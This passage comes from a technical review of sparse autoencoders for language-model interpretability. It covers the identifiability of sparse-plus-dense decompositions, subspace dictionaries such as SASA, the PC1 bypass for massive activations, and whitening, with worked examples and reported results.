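Mardani, Mateos and Giannakis (2012), in *Recovery of Low-Rank Plus Compressed Sparse Matrices*, handle this case. They were looking for rare traffic anomalies in computer networks, and their model is

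Y = L + D S

In SAE terms, each column of Y is an activation, D is a dictionary with at least as many atoms as dimensions, and S has one row per latent and one column per token. They assume D is known and minimise the same two norms as before.

The split can now fail to be unique in two ways. The first is that the code S can change while D S stays the same. If D contains both u and −u, adding 1 to both latents adds u − u = 0 to D S. The antipodal pairs that Sun and colleagues found among dense latents come close to this, although minimising ‖S‖₁ normally sets one latent in each pair to zero.

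Content can also move between L and D S without raising the rank of L. This happens when an atom lies in the span of L's directions, or when a latent rises and falls with the dense signal. Suppose a dense direction b has coefficients 2, 1 and 3 on three tokens, and a latent with atom d takes the same values. The three activations are 2(b + d), (b + d) and 3(b + d), so the single dense direction b + d describes them completely, even if d points well away from b. A latent that follows the dense signal closely is therefore hard to separate from it.

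Mardani and colleagues prove that the split is unique if and only if both ambiguities are avoided, provided one already knows the space L occupies and which latents are active on each token. Without that knowledge, their recovery theorem also requires that no row or column of S have more than k nonzero entries and that any k atoms behave roughly like perpendicular vectors, a property called restricted isometry.

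The limit on columns is the familiar cap on the number of active latents per token. The limit on rows caps the number of tokens on which any one latent is active, and SAEs don't satisfy it. Restricted isometry fails once k exceeds 2,304, because more than 2,304 vectors in a 2,304-dimensional space are linearly dependent. A latent active on 10% of tokens passes that number after about 23,000 tokens, and one with the average density of 0.5% passes it after about 470,000. SAE training runs use hundreds of millions of tokens or more, so the theorem can't cover an SAE's training data.

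A smaller sample might satisfy the limit, but the other conditions are impractical to check because computing the restricted isometry constant is NP-hard. Mardani and colleagues instead prove that certain random matrices satisfy the conditions with high probability. Their random model spreads the nonzero entries evenly over rows and columns, so it has no dense latents.

Overcompleteness weakens the guarantee even when L is zero. One sufficient condition for recovering the code of unit-length atoms is

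k < ½(1 + 1/θ)

where θ is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. For 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, θ is about 0.12, which allows four active latents. The Gemma Scope SAE described earlier uses about 80 on average. A single antipodal pair with a cosine of −0.95 reduces the limit to one. These are worst-case conditions, and recovery may succeed when they fail, but then no theorem of this kind guarantees it.

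### When the dictionary is learned too

An SAE has to learn D as well, which adds an ambiguity that a known dictionary rules out. Leave out the mean and the error, and write the activation as x = B u + D z. The columns of B are the dense directions, and u holds their coefficients. For any matrix C of the right shape,

B u + D z = B (u − C z) + (D + B C) z

The right-hand side has the same code z, the same number of dense directions and the same reconstruction. But each atom has a combination of the dense directions added to it, and the dense coefficients change to compensate. So even if one knew z exactly, the activations would determine only the part of each atom outside the dense span.

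For example, let B be the single direction (1, 0), and let the atom be (0.6, 0.8), with u = 5 and z = 2. Then

x = 5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.2, 1.6)

With z still at 2, an atom of (0, 0.8) and a dense coefficient of 6.2 give the same x, and so do an atom of (1, 0.8) and a dense coefficient of 4.2.

Assuming that the dense signal u is unrelated to the latent z can settle the matter. Under this assumption, if horizontal coordinates are 1.2 higher on average on tokens with z = 2 than on tokens with z = 0, the atom has a horizontal part of 0.6. Without it, a vertical atom could produce the same data if the dense signal were 1.2 higher on the tokens with z = 2. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence beyond the activations, such as how later layers respond to changing the dense signal while holding the latent fixed.

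### What projection does to the atoms

A common way to choose the dense component is to project the activation onto a fixed subspace, as in the PC1 bypass of Delisle and Tan. If the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors, the projection onto their span is P = B Bᵀ, and Q = I − P returns what is left. Since P B = B and Q B = 0,

P x = P B u + P D z = B u + P D z

Q x = Q B u + Q D z = Q D z

The dictionary receives Q x, which contains none of the dense signal. But the dense component P x is B u plus the part of every active atom that lies in the dense span.

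In the example, P x is (6.2, 0) and Q x is (0, 1.6). The dense coefficient is 6.2 instead of 5 because the atom adds 2 × 0.6. The dictionary can learn only the vertical part of the atom. If atoms have unit length, the learned atom is (0, 1) and its latent is 1.6 instead of 2.

The two parts still add up to exactly (6.2, 1.6). FVU and splice cost depend only on the sum, so neither can detect that the split is wrong.

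An atom d that lies entirely inside the dense span disappears from the dictionary, since Q d = 0 when Q projects out that span, and its contribution becomes part of the dense coefficient. Projection can also merge atoms. Suppose the dense span is the first axis and two features have atoms (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is only 0.28. Outside the dense span, both atoms equal (0, 0.8), so one latent responds to both features. If the true dense coefficient is u = 5 and the active feature has z = 2, the first feature gives x = (6.2, 1.6) and the second gives x = (3.8, 1.6). The two features then differ only in the fitted dense coefficient, 6.2 or 3.8, which is hard to interpret without knowing u.

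These effects are milder in a large space if the atoms point in random directions. Projecting out 24 of 2,304 dimensions removes about 1% of a random atom's squared length. But the projections of many active atoms onto the removed dimensions add up. With 80 active latents, each with a value of 1, their combined projection onto one dense direction is typically about √80/48, or 0.19. Real projections are probably larger, because PCA selects directions of high variance, which high-variance atoms help determine.

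PC1 can also differ from the direction of the dense signal. Suppose u and z in the example are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. PC1 then lies about 7° from horizontal, tilted towards the atom, so removing it would leave some of the dense signal in the dictionary's input.

A different linear map could do better here. The vector w = (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the dense direction and 0 with the atom (0.6, 0.8), so w·x = 6.2 − 1.2 = 5, the correct dense coefficient. A low-rank path trained jointly with the dictionary, like that of Deng and colleagues, could learn such a map because it doesn't have to be a perpendicular projection. But to exclude every atom's contribution, w would need a dot product of zero with all of them. The atoms of an overcomplete dictionary normally span the whole space, so only the zero vector meets this condition, and no nonzero linear dense component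 can exclude them all.

### Animals and attributes

In the examples so far, one split was correct, but the data weren't enough to identify it. Interpretability researchers have also debated a thought experiment in which the sparse and dense descriptions both match something in the model. Suppose a model has features for 1,000 animals, each present on few tokens. Their directions all lie in a 50-dimensional subspace spanned by 50 attributes, such as size, furriness and tail length. "Elephant" is then both a sparse feature and a combination of 50 attribute values, most of them nonzero.

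Some circuits, which are small parts of the model's computation, read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read attributes. For example, one might connect furry animals with allergies, and another might use the size direction for both houses and animals. The model therefore uses both the animals and the attributes as variables.

Adding the two descriptions counts the activation twice. In a two-dimensional example, let size be (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and bear (0.8, 0.6). The activation on a token about a bear can be written as 1 × bear or as 0.8 × size + 0.6 × furriness. The sum of the two descriptions is (1.6, 1.2), twice the activation.

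Halving every coefficient corrects the sum, but the bear latent would then be 0.5, while a circuit that reads the bear direction receives 1. The missing half would reach that circuit through the attribute latents. In the full example, the elephant circuit would connect to the elephant latent and all 50 attribute latents, and a circuit that reads one attribute would connect to all 1,000 animal latents. So a dictionary can contain all 1,050 directions, but its coefficients can't all equal the values that the circuits use.

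The same choice arises in a hybrid model. A dense component of rank 50 can reproduce the animal activations exactly, so all 1,000 animal atoms disappear from the dictionary. An ordinary SAE can also reproduce them exactly, with one active latent per token. Training a hybrid jointly favours the attributes, because the dense component can represent them without penalty, while training an SAE alone favours the animals. In both cases, the choice does not depend on which directions the network's circuits read.

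*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a more general version of this problem. It distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain their statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. It claims that studying activations in isolation seems likely to find features of the activations.

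Critics of the animal example objected that a model with only attribute directions does not represent elephants separately from their attributes. An elephant and a rabbit with identical attributes would have identical activations, so a true elephant feature would need its own label direction. On this view, the attributes are the basic units because they can vary freely, and a good dictionary should learn them instead of their common combinations.

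The proponent replied that some circuits respond specifically to those combinations. Describing the elephant circuit by attributes takes 50 connections and obscures a simple lookup, as describing it by individual neurons would. The model can also represent a tiny elephant by adding the "tiny" direction to the elephant direction. The two interfere because an elephant typically has a coefficient of about 1/√50, or 0.14, on each attribute, but this is ordinary superposition. The proponent also expected the problem to remain if each animal had a label in 50 extra random dimensions, but did not work out a proof.

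Another objection concerned fine-tuning, or further training on new data. Suppose fine-tuning teaches the model how many points each animal's name scores in Scrabble. Old circuits would still check for "grey and big and mammal", and new ones would also check for "high-scoring". An interpreter who called both combinations "elephant" would miss the difference. The proponent agreed this would be a mistake, but noted that directions can shift during fine-tuning in any model, so a good method should report two related features.

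A third participant suggested choosing the shorter description for each token. An ordinary rabbit would need only the rabbit latent, and an unusually cute one would need the rabbit latent plus a small amount of "cute". A hybrid could represent this if its dense component held only how each animal differs from a typical one of its kind. Projection can't do that because it moves all of each animal's attribute content into the dense component.

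The debate didn't settle how common this geometry is in real models. The proponent guessed that it is very common, because a model's many circuits have no obvious reason to share one set of directions. The ambiguity matters for hybrids even if the critics are right about what counts as a feature, because both descriptions can have low error.

### Dictionaries of small subspaces

The attributes in this example are dense only among animal tokens. If 1% of tokens concern animals, the attributes are inactive on the other 99%. Both a dense component that runs on every token and a dictionary in which every latent has a single direction are poor matches for them. Another option is a dictionary of small subspaces, where few groups of latents are active on each token but most latents within an active group are active.

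In the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) of Dalili and Mahdavi, the encoder computes a short vector of signed numbers, p_g = E_g x, for each group g. The model keeps the s groups with the largest norms ‖p_g‖, sets the others to zero, and sums D_g p_g over the groups it kept. The sparsity limit applies to the number of groups, so using every coordinate in an active group counts the same as using one.

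In the two-dimensional animal example, a single group can hold the whole plane. For a bear, the group's code is (0.8, 0.6). Reading this code along the bear direction gives 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and along the size direction gives 0.8. Both values match what the circuits receive, and the activation appears only once in the sum. The full example would need a group with a code of at least 50 numbers.

Dalili and Mahdavi also give a lower bound on how many single-direction atoms such a feature needs. Suppose a feature occupies n dimensions, contributes a vector of length t, and may use at most k atoms at once, with k below n. If its values fill at least a small patch of directions, reconstructing them all to within an error ε takes at least a constant times (t/ε)^((n−k)/k) atoms. For a circle and one active atom, an error of 1% of the radius takes about 160 atoms, each covering a line through the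 centre. With six dimensions and one active atom, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32. But once k reaches n, n atoms are enough.

Allowing more active atoms may not prevent splitting, because extra directions can lower a penalty on the sum of latent values. With atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), the point (0.71, 0.71) has a penalty of 1.42, and adding a diagonal atom reduces it to 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such a direction lowers the penalised loss, but note that this doesn't establish what TopK training does.

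The SASA paper proves a recovery result for data that contain a single feature, spread uniformly over a sphere in its subspace. If the group is wide enough and the penalty on each group's rank is small enough, every optimal solution uses one group that spans exactly that subspace. The proof doesn't cover several features at once. For that case the paper cites a condition for recovering s active groups from a known dictionary, s < ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ here is the largest cosine between directions in different groups. With 20 active groups, μ would have to be below 1/39, or about 0.026, but even two random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036.

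The experiments are more encouraging, although they come with a loss of accuracy. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small with 4,096 groups of six coordinates and 20 groups active on each token. They compared it with three ordinary SAE designs with the same number of atoms and active coordinates. They then trained a linear classifier on the values of units that detect a concept family, such as weekdays, to test whether those units also encode which member is present. The classifier reached 86.2% accuracy using one SASA group and 68.9% using up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE.

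SASA also reduced absorption, in which the main latents for a feature fail to activate and other latents represent it instead. On a test using the first letters of words, complete absorption fell from 21.4% in the best ordinary SAE to 8.7%. SASA also did better on a second absorption test, on concept families, but that comparison was less even because it scored whole groups against single latents.

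SASA scored worse than the ordinary SAEs on reconstruction and interpretability. It recovered 98.7% of the loss that deleting the activation would cause, compared with 99.6% to 99.7% for the ordinary SAEs, so the remaining increase in loss was roughly three to four times as large. It scored 83.2% on an automated interpretability test, compared with 86.3% to 88.4%. A single description may fit a group less well because the group combines several related values.

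A separate test on Mistral-7B suggests that the model uses some of these subspaces. Removing the month group's subspace lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing control subspaces left it at about 85% or higher.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports a similar approach called block-sparse featurizers. Its researchers built several versions, all of which recovered curved, multi-dimensional concept representations. Removing the ReLU mattered in every version, which fits the role of signed coordinates in SASA.

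A hybrid's dense component resembles a group that is active on every token but doesn't take one of the s places. Subspace dictionaries avoid the choice between the animals and the attributes, but they don't identify natural axes within a group, because rotating a group's coordinates and applying the inverse rotation to its decoder leaves the reconstruction, the length of p_g and the rank penalty unchanged. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that interpreting a group often still takes manual inspection. The ambiguity of learned atoms also remains. If one group is always active, its coefficients can compensate for adding any amount of its directions to the other groups' decoders, as in the identity with C.

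## Removing the mean and leading principal components before training

The simplest dense component is the mean activation, a constant vector included in every reconstruction. Without it, some latents would have to fire on every token to reconstruct what all activations share. Subtracting the mean requires no extra coefficient per token, since the vector is the same for all of them. But subtracting a constant leaves the variance unchanged, so it doesn't help with high-variance directions.

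In the 2010s, researchers working with word vectors subtracted the mean and then projected out the top few principal components, because nearly all words had large values along these directions, which obscured differences in meaning. Delisle and Tan cite a 2021 finding by Timkey and van Schijndel that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between token vectors inside transformers.

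Delisle and Tan remove only PC1 before training an SAE. They argue that a dominant PC1 distorts two standard SAE metrics, the share of variance the SAE explains and how much deleting a single latent harms the model.

### Massive activations

PC1 dominates because of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector on a few tokens. Early feed-forward layers write them into the residual stream, where they turn those tokens into attention sinks.

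Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so a few such tokens can account for most of it. Suppose 1% of tokens have a value of 1,000 along some direction and the rest have 0. The mean along that direction is 10, and the variance is 0.01 × 990² + 0.99 × 10² = 9,900. If the variances in all other directions total 300, this direction accounts for 9,900/10,200, or 97%, of the total variance.

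The same tokens also pull the mean towards themselves, which would explain why PC1 and the mean have a cosine of 0.95 in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. In the example, subtracting the mean shifts every token by 10 and leaves the variance at 9,900.

Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component (PC1) explained between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In Pythia-160M, PC1 explained 5% of the variance of the token embeddings, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. Its share fell to 45% near the end of the model and to 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, it stayed between 4% and 5% at every layer, so PC1's dominance comes from training.

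### High variance without frequent activity

A direction can hold most of the variance and still matter on very few tokens. To locate the massive activations, Delisle and Tan refitted PC1 without the first token of each sequence. PC1's share of the variance fell from 97% in both models to 4% in GPT-2 and 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In these two models, PC1 mostly separates the first token from the rest.

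Other models have massive activations at positions besides the first. Excluding the first position barely changed Qwen-2.5-7B's share, from 99.9% to 99.7%, although only about 2% of its tokens have very large norms. In Gemma-2-2B, excluding the first position lowered the share from 77% to 67%, and excluding all special tokens, such as the start-of-text marker, lowered it to 15%.

A latent that fired only on these tokens would have a density of one or two percent, far below the 10% threshold for a dense latent. The projection onto PC1 is therefore dense only in the weak sense that every token has some value along the direction, which makes it one of the ambiguous cases from the discussion of robust PCA. The dense latents that Sun and colleagues found along PC1 are probably partly a different phenomenon, because they come from Gemma Scope SAEs, which leave out the start-of-text token.

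The models depend on PC1. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 coefficient with the overall average, next-token loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2, from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama, and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen. When they used the average for the token's position in the sequence, the GPT-2 and Llama losses returned almost exactly to their original values, so later layers in these models apparently use PC1 only to distinguish the first token from the rest. Qwen's loss was still 4.44 with the positional average, so its PC1 carries more specific information.

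The PC1 coefficient otherwise contains little information. In Pythia-1.4B, its correlation with the length of the activation exceeds 0.999. Across the models, a linear prediction from the coefficient explains at most 6% of the variation in next-token entropy and about 1% of the variation in token frequency.

### Why each run rebuilds PC1 differently

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, usually with five random seeds per model. Each SAE has 64 active latents and four latents per activation dimension, so the dictionaries are small, with 3,072 latents for GPT-2 and 32,768 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. They measure a latent's importance by how much next-token loss rises when the latent is set to zero in the reconstruction. They call a latent "shared" with another run if its atom has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some atom from that run.

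In seven of the ten models, the 50 most important latents recurred less often across runs than the dictionary as a whole. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of these 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. One would expect the opposite, since the model and data should determine the most important latents most strongly.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let PC1 be the horizontal direction, and let a token's activation be (6, 0) after subtracting the mean. One latent with atom (1, 0) and value 6 reconstructs it exactly. So do two latents with atoms (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each with value 6, because their horizontal parts add up to 6 and their vertical parts cancel.

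Both solutions have zero error and fit easily within a budget of 64 latents. The TopK loss measures only error, so it doesn't favor either one. With more dimensions, another run could use the pair (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87), whose components along the third axis cancel. Atoms from this pair and the earlier one have a cosine similarity of only 0.25, so they would not count as shared. Delisle and Tan prove that a signal along one line has infinitely many such exact solutions.

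The cancellation also makes the latents look important. If we delete one latent of the original pair, the reconstruction becomes (3, 5.2) or (3, −5.2), and the squared error rises from 0 to 36. Of this, 27 is in the vertical direction, where the activation is zero. Deleting both latents also gives an error of 36, but none of it is vertical. The error from deleting one latent grows as the atoms turn away from PC1. At 80° instead of 60°, each latent needs a value of about 17, and deleting one gives an error of about 300.

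An L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the latent values, breaks the tie in favor of the aligned atom. Its sum is 6, while the pair's is 12. In general, a pair at an angle θ to PC1 needs latent values that sum to |a|/cos θ to rebuild a signal of size |a|. For unit-length atoms, the sum needed to rebuild an activation is at least the activation's length, and equals it only if every active atom points exactly along the activation.

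### Tiles in trained dictionaries

In real dictionaries, Delisle and Tan measured each latent's alignment with PC1 as the squared cosine between its atom and PC1. Latents with an alignment below about 0.01 recurred at the normal rate for the dictionary. Those with higher alignments, up to 0.6, recurred at rates of only 0% to 2.6%. Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles, and each model had 38 to 106 of them. An alignment of 0.01 is a cosine of 0.1, so a tile's atom can be at an angle of 84° to PC1.

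Five of the ten dictionaries also had one or two latents with an alignment above 0.6, and these recurred in every run. Tiles make up about 1% of the latents in use but account for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of total importance. In the most affected models, they occupy the top ranks.

Two further measurements support the cancellation account. Deleting only the part of a latent's contribution outside PC1 caused 88% to 100% of the full damage in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen, although the reconstruction of PC1 stayed intact. The second measurement was the ratio of the total squared length of the latents' contributions outside PC1 to the squared length of their sum, which is large when the contributions cancel. This ratio was 457 in Qwen, about 2 in Gemma-2-9B, and close to 1 for random sets of latents.

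Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 latents that recur from 6% to 95%, while the mean number of active latents and the content FVU changed by less than 1%. In SAEs that use a ReLU and an L1 penalty, 95% to 100% of the top latents recurred in all eight models tested. TopK, BatchTopK and a version of JumpReLU had low recurrence rates wherever PC1 accounted for at least 93% of the variance.

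But the penalty didn't replace the tiles with a few aligned latents, which is what the two-atom example predicts. Instead, the number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to about 1,300, and 72% of these now recurred. The L1 penalty evidently makes runs divide PC1 more consistently, but it doesn't stop them from dividing it. The strength of the penalty is also hard to set. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with clipped gradients, the same setting left 0.05 active latents per token, so the SAE stopped working.

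Initializing one latent along PC1, without any penalty, removed the tiles. In GPT-2, the median number of tiles fell from 65 to one, and sharing in the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 68%. But reconstruction got worse, with content FVU rising from 0.149 to 0.165.

### What the variance explained can hide

Squared error splits exactly into a part along PC1 and a part outside it. If w₁ is the share of variance along PC1, then

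FVU = w₁ × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU_content

where FVU_PC1 is the fraction unexplained along PC1 alone. The SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of the total error lying along it, so the first term nearly vanishes and

FVU_content ≈ FVU / (1 − w₁)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.888% of the variance (w₁), leaving 0.112% for all other components. The SAE's total FVU is 0.00037, so it explains 99.96% of the variance. Dividing 0.00037 by 0.00112 gives a content FVU of 0.33, which means the SAE misses a third of the variance outside PC1. The total FVU understates this error by a factor of about 890.

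In the nine models where Delisle and Tan made this comparison, the approximation was accurate to within 0.2%. The standard SAEs left 11% to 33% of the content unexplained, much less than the 34% to 74% left by the 64 principal components after PC1.

This problem affects some published SAEs more than others. The median ratio of content FVU to total FVU is 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 but between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. Individual SAEs can differ from these medians. For a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the kind used as an example earlier, Delisle and Tan measured a total FVU of 0.21 and a content FVU of 0.26, a ratio of about 1.2.

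Preprocessing explains much of the difference. OpenAI's SAEs rescale every activation to the same length, which shrinks the massive ones. One of these SAEs has a ratio of 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones. Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen models, was trained without activations that had extreme norms. Its SAEs have a median ratio of 98.8 when evaluated on all tokens. Leaving out the 0.8% of tokens with the largest norms lowers it to about 1.03 in the early and middle layers.

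### The PC1 bypass

The remedy is the PC1 bypass outlined earlier, which trains the SAE on activations without their PC1 part and then restores that part exactly. If v is the unit vector along PC1, P = v vᵀ and Q = I − P, the reconstruction is

x̂ = μ + b + D z(Q(x − μ)) + P(x − μ)

where μ is the mean and b is a small learned correction.

The token (6, 2) in the example reaches the dictionary as (0, 2), so no latents have to cancel to produce the 6. The bypass doesn't isolate the massive activation perfectly, because P(x − μ) also contains the PC1 part of every content atom, as we saw in the derivation for projections.

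The table gives the main results of Delisle and Tan. Each pair of numbers compares a standard SAE with one trained with the bypass.

| Model | Variance on PC1 | Top-50 sharing | Dictionary sharing | Content FVU | Splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 6% → 73% | 47% → 44% | 0.141 → 0.137 | 0.081 → 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 82% | 48% → 81% | 47% → 46% | 0.113 → 0.112 | 0.176 → 0.175 |
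| Pythia-160M | 93% | 13% → 83% | 49% → 47% | 0.149 → 0.147 | 0.159 → 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 6% → 92% | 63% → 59% | 0.227 → 0.223 | 0.108 → 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 4% → 96% | 62% → 61% | 0.284 → 0.278 | 0.238 → 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 40% → 95% | 66% → 68% | 0.255 → 0.243 | 0.089 → 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% → 100% | 48% → 61% | 0.330 → 0.218 | 0.115 → 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 87% → 94% | 58% → 62% | 0.208 → 0.206 | 0.089 → 0.084 |
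| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 92% → 95% | 58% → 61% | 0.217 → 0.215 | 0.080 → 0.078 |

The important latents became far more reproducible wherever they had been unstable. Reconstruction improved much less. Content FVU fell by 34% in Qwen but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. Splice cost fell by 44% in Qwen and by at most 11% elsewhere.

Reconstruction improves partly because latents are no longer needed to reconstruct PC1. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen had atoms partly aligned with PC1. In Qwen, an average of 27 such latents were active even on ordinary tokens, which may explain why this model benefited most.

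In the table, the bypass has one extra coefficient. With the total held equal, at 63 latents plus the PC1 coefficient, it kept 99% of the improvement in content FVU in Qwen and 68% to 80% in three other models. Splicing in this bypass SAE gave Qwen a loss of 2.465, compared with 2.505 for the standard SAE. Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B also did slightly better with the bypass, but GPT-2 did slightly worse, at 4.116 against 4.114, so the advantage in spliced loss is clear only in Qwen.

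### What the bypass leaves unchanged

The bypass has little effect on how much of the whole dictionary recurs across runs. In the table, between 44% and 68% of latents recur with or without it, and only Qwen shows a large gain. Most of the instability in SAE training therefore has some other cause. The Gemma models gained little because their top latents were already reproducible. The last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, also gained little.

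In the vision model DINOv2-base, PC1 holds 96% of the variance in image-patch activations. The bypass lowered content FVU only from 0.343 to 0.333, and it even made the dictionary less reproducible, with the share of latents that recur falling from 29% to 17%.

Automated interpretability scores improved only for the important latents. The test resembled that of Smith and colleagues, but one language model wrote the descriptions and another predicted where the latents fire, scored by AUC. For the top 100 latents of Pythia-1.4B, adding the bypass raised the AUC from 0.55 to 0.73 with one pairing of models and from 0.67 to 0.74 when the two models swapped roles. With the first pairing, random latents scored 0.77 without the bypass and 0.76 with it.

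So the bypass replaced the top-ranked latents, which were unusually hard to describe, with ordinary ones, but the typical latent was no easier to describe. The top latents' score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama and also fell in Gemma-2-2B. The Llama score may have fallen because its tiles fire almost exclusively on the start-of-text token, which is easy to describe and detect.

Delisle and Tan tested sparse probing by training classifiers on 20 selected latents for four tasks, including sentiment and news topics. The bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. Removing PC1 from the full activations also had almost no effect on classifiers, which fits the finding that PC1 holds little information about content.

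To test steering, the team tried to flip a model's choice between "is" and "are". They selected five of the top 50 latents and copied in their values from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. An edit counted as a success only if changing a noun other than the subject did not change the choice. With the standard ranking, no edit succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With the bypass, 7%, 38% and 2% succeeded, respectively. Gemma-2-2B stayed at about 64%, and Pythia-160M stayed at zero. The gain also depends on the task. On a test of identifying the recipient in a sentence, the success rate stayed below 4% in every model except GPT-2.

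### The same ranking without retraining

One can also keep an existing SAE and leave the tiles out of the ranking, which doesn't change the reconstruction. Delisle and Tan excluded every latent with a PC1 alignment of 0.01 or more, which removed 0.7% to 3.9% of the latents in use. The top 50 remaining latents recurred at rates of 78% to 96%, and steering had success rates of 9% in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen. Both results were about the same as with the bypass.

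The excluded latents were much less important than they had seemed. In GPT-2, deleting one of the original top 50 latents raised the loss by 0.097 on average, compared with 0.013 for the new top 50 and 0.014 with the bypass.

The results also depend on how latents are deleted. Setting one tiling latent to zero is an extreme intervention, because the other tiling latents still produce their usual values and nothing cancels them. Delisle and Tan therefore also replaced each nonzero value with another nonzero value that the same latent had taken elsewhere. In GPT-2, the top 50 latents of the standard SAE then recurred at a rate of 83%, nearly the same as the 85% with the bypass. The standard SAE's top 50 remained unstable in Pythia-1.4B (28%, against 96% with the bypass) and in Qwen (52%, against 98%). The instability in GPT-2 therefore comes mostly from the zeroing, whereas in the other two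 models the choice of latents is itself unstable.

Leaving the first token position out of the importance calculation also fixes GPT-2's problem. In a ten-seed replication, it raised top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 70%, slightly more than the bypass did. Removing tokens with very large norms from the training data worked as well as the bypass on ordinary tokens, with a content FVU of 0.134 for both. But an SAE trained this way fails badly on the removed tokens, and its content FVU over all GPT-2 tokens was 77. In Qwen, removing these tokens was worse than no preprocessing even on ordinary tokens, with a content FVU of 0.34 compared with 0.28.

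A single rank-1 component thus helps in different ways in different models. In GPT-2 it mainly corrects for one unusual position per sequence, which a better choice of evaluation tokens also does. In Qwen it gives a noticeably better dictionary.

### Removing more than one component

If PC1 caused the trouble only because of its high variance, removing further components might help too. Delisle and Tan tested this on layer 6 of Pythia-160M with two seeds and one million training tokens.

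| Principal components removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-50 latents that recur | 4% | 86% | 90% | 84% | 80% | 74% | 84% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from removing the first component. With only 50 latents, one latent changes the rate by about two percentage points, so the differences between 74% and 90% may be noise. PC2 holds less than 1% of the variance at this layer, so there may have been no other dominant direction to remove. The test measures only the reproducibility of the top latents, so it doesn't show whether removing 20 components makes the rest of the dictionary better or worse.

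The bypass extends to crosscoders, which are SAEs that describe two sets of activations with one dictionary. On Pythia-1.4B activations from two layers, or from two stages of training, bypassing PC1 in both inputs raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from about 3% to 93% and reduced the content FVU by about a fifth.

### Whitening

Whitening rescales every principal component to the same variance instead of removing any. In the toy case from the start, the centred points (±10, ±1) become (±1, ±1) when we divide the horizontal coordinate by 10 and the vertical one by 1. PC1's share falls from 99% to half, and no direction dominates. In general, with the principal components as the columns of E and their variances in a diagonal matrix Λ, the whitened activation is

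y = Λ^(−1/2) Eᵀ (x − μ)

The inverse map restores the original scale after decoding. Whitening has long been used in sparse coding, an older method for learning dictionaries, to stop the directions of highest variance from determining the result.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, used the SAEBench test suite to evaluate whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The accuracy of single-latent probes rose from about 0.76 to 0.81 for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. Reconstruction got worse, with the variance explained falling from 0.81 to 0.77 for ReLU and from 0.84 to 0.79 for TopK.

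For TopK, SAEBench's score for preserving the model's predictions fell from 0.990 to 0.968. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, so this 2% drop roughly tripled the shortfall, from 0.010 to 0.032.

Two other tests check whether deleting a few latents removes one concept and leaves others alone. Whitening improved these scores by 54% and 372% for ReLU SAEs, but not significantly for TopK SAEs. The 372% gain was an increase from 0.02 to 0.10, which is still below the 0.14 that a TopK SAE scored without whitening. Whitening may therefore mostly fix a weakness of ReLU SAEs that TopK SAEs don't have.

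Delisle and Tan compared whitening with the bypass at 64 total coefficients. In Qwen, whitening reduced content error by 39% and the bypass by 38%, and the loss after splicing in the reconstruction was also nearly identical. But whitening raised total error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE, while the bypass lowered it. The bypass returns PC1 exactly, whereas whitening makes it just one of 3,584 equally weighted directions, so the training loss no longer heavily penalizes errors in PC1.

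The two methods also had almost the same content errors in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, and whitening was slightly worse than no preprocessing in Gemma-2-2B. This may be because whitening amplifies low-variance directions, some of which may be noise. Sarawatula and Klindt raise this concern about their own method and suggest combining it with noise removal.

### Keeping the directions that affect the output

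Variance is only a proxy for importance to the model. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) instead chooses directions by their effect on the output. It estimates the Jacobian matrix J, averaged over 1,000 short prompts. J measures how much each entry of the final-layer activation changes in response to a small change in each entry of the activation at the layer under study.

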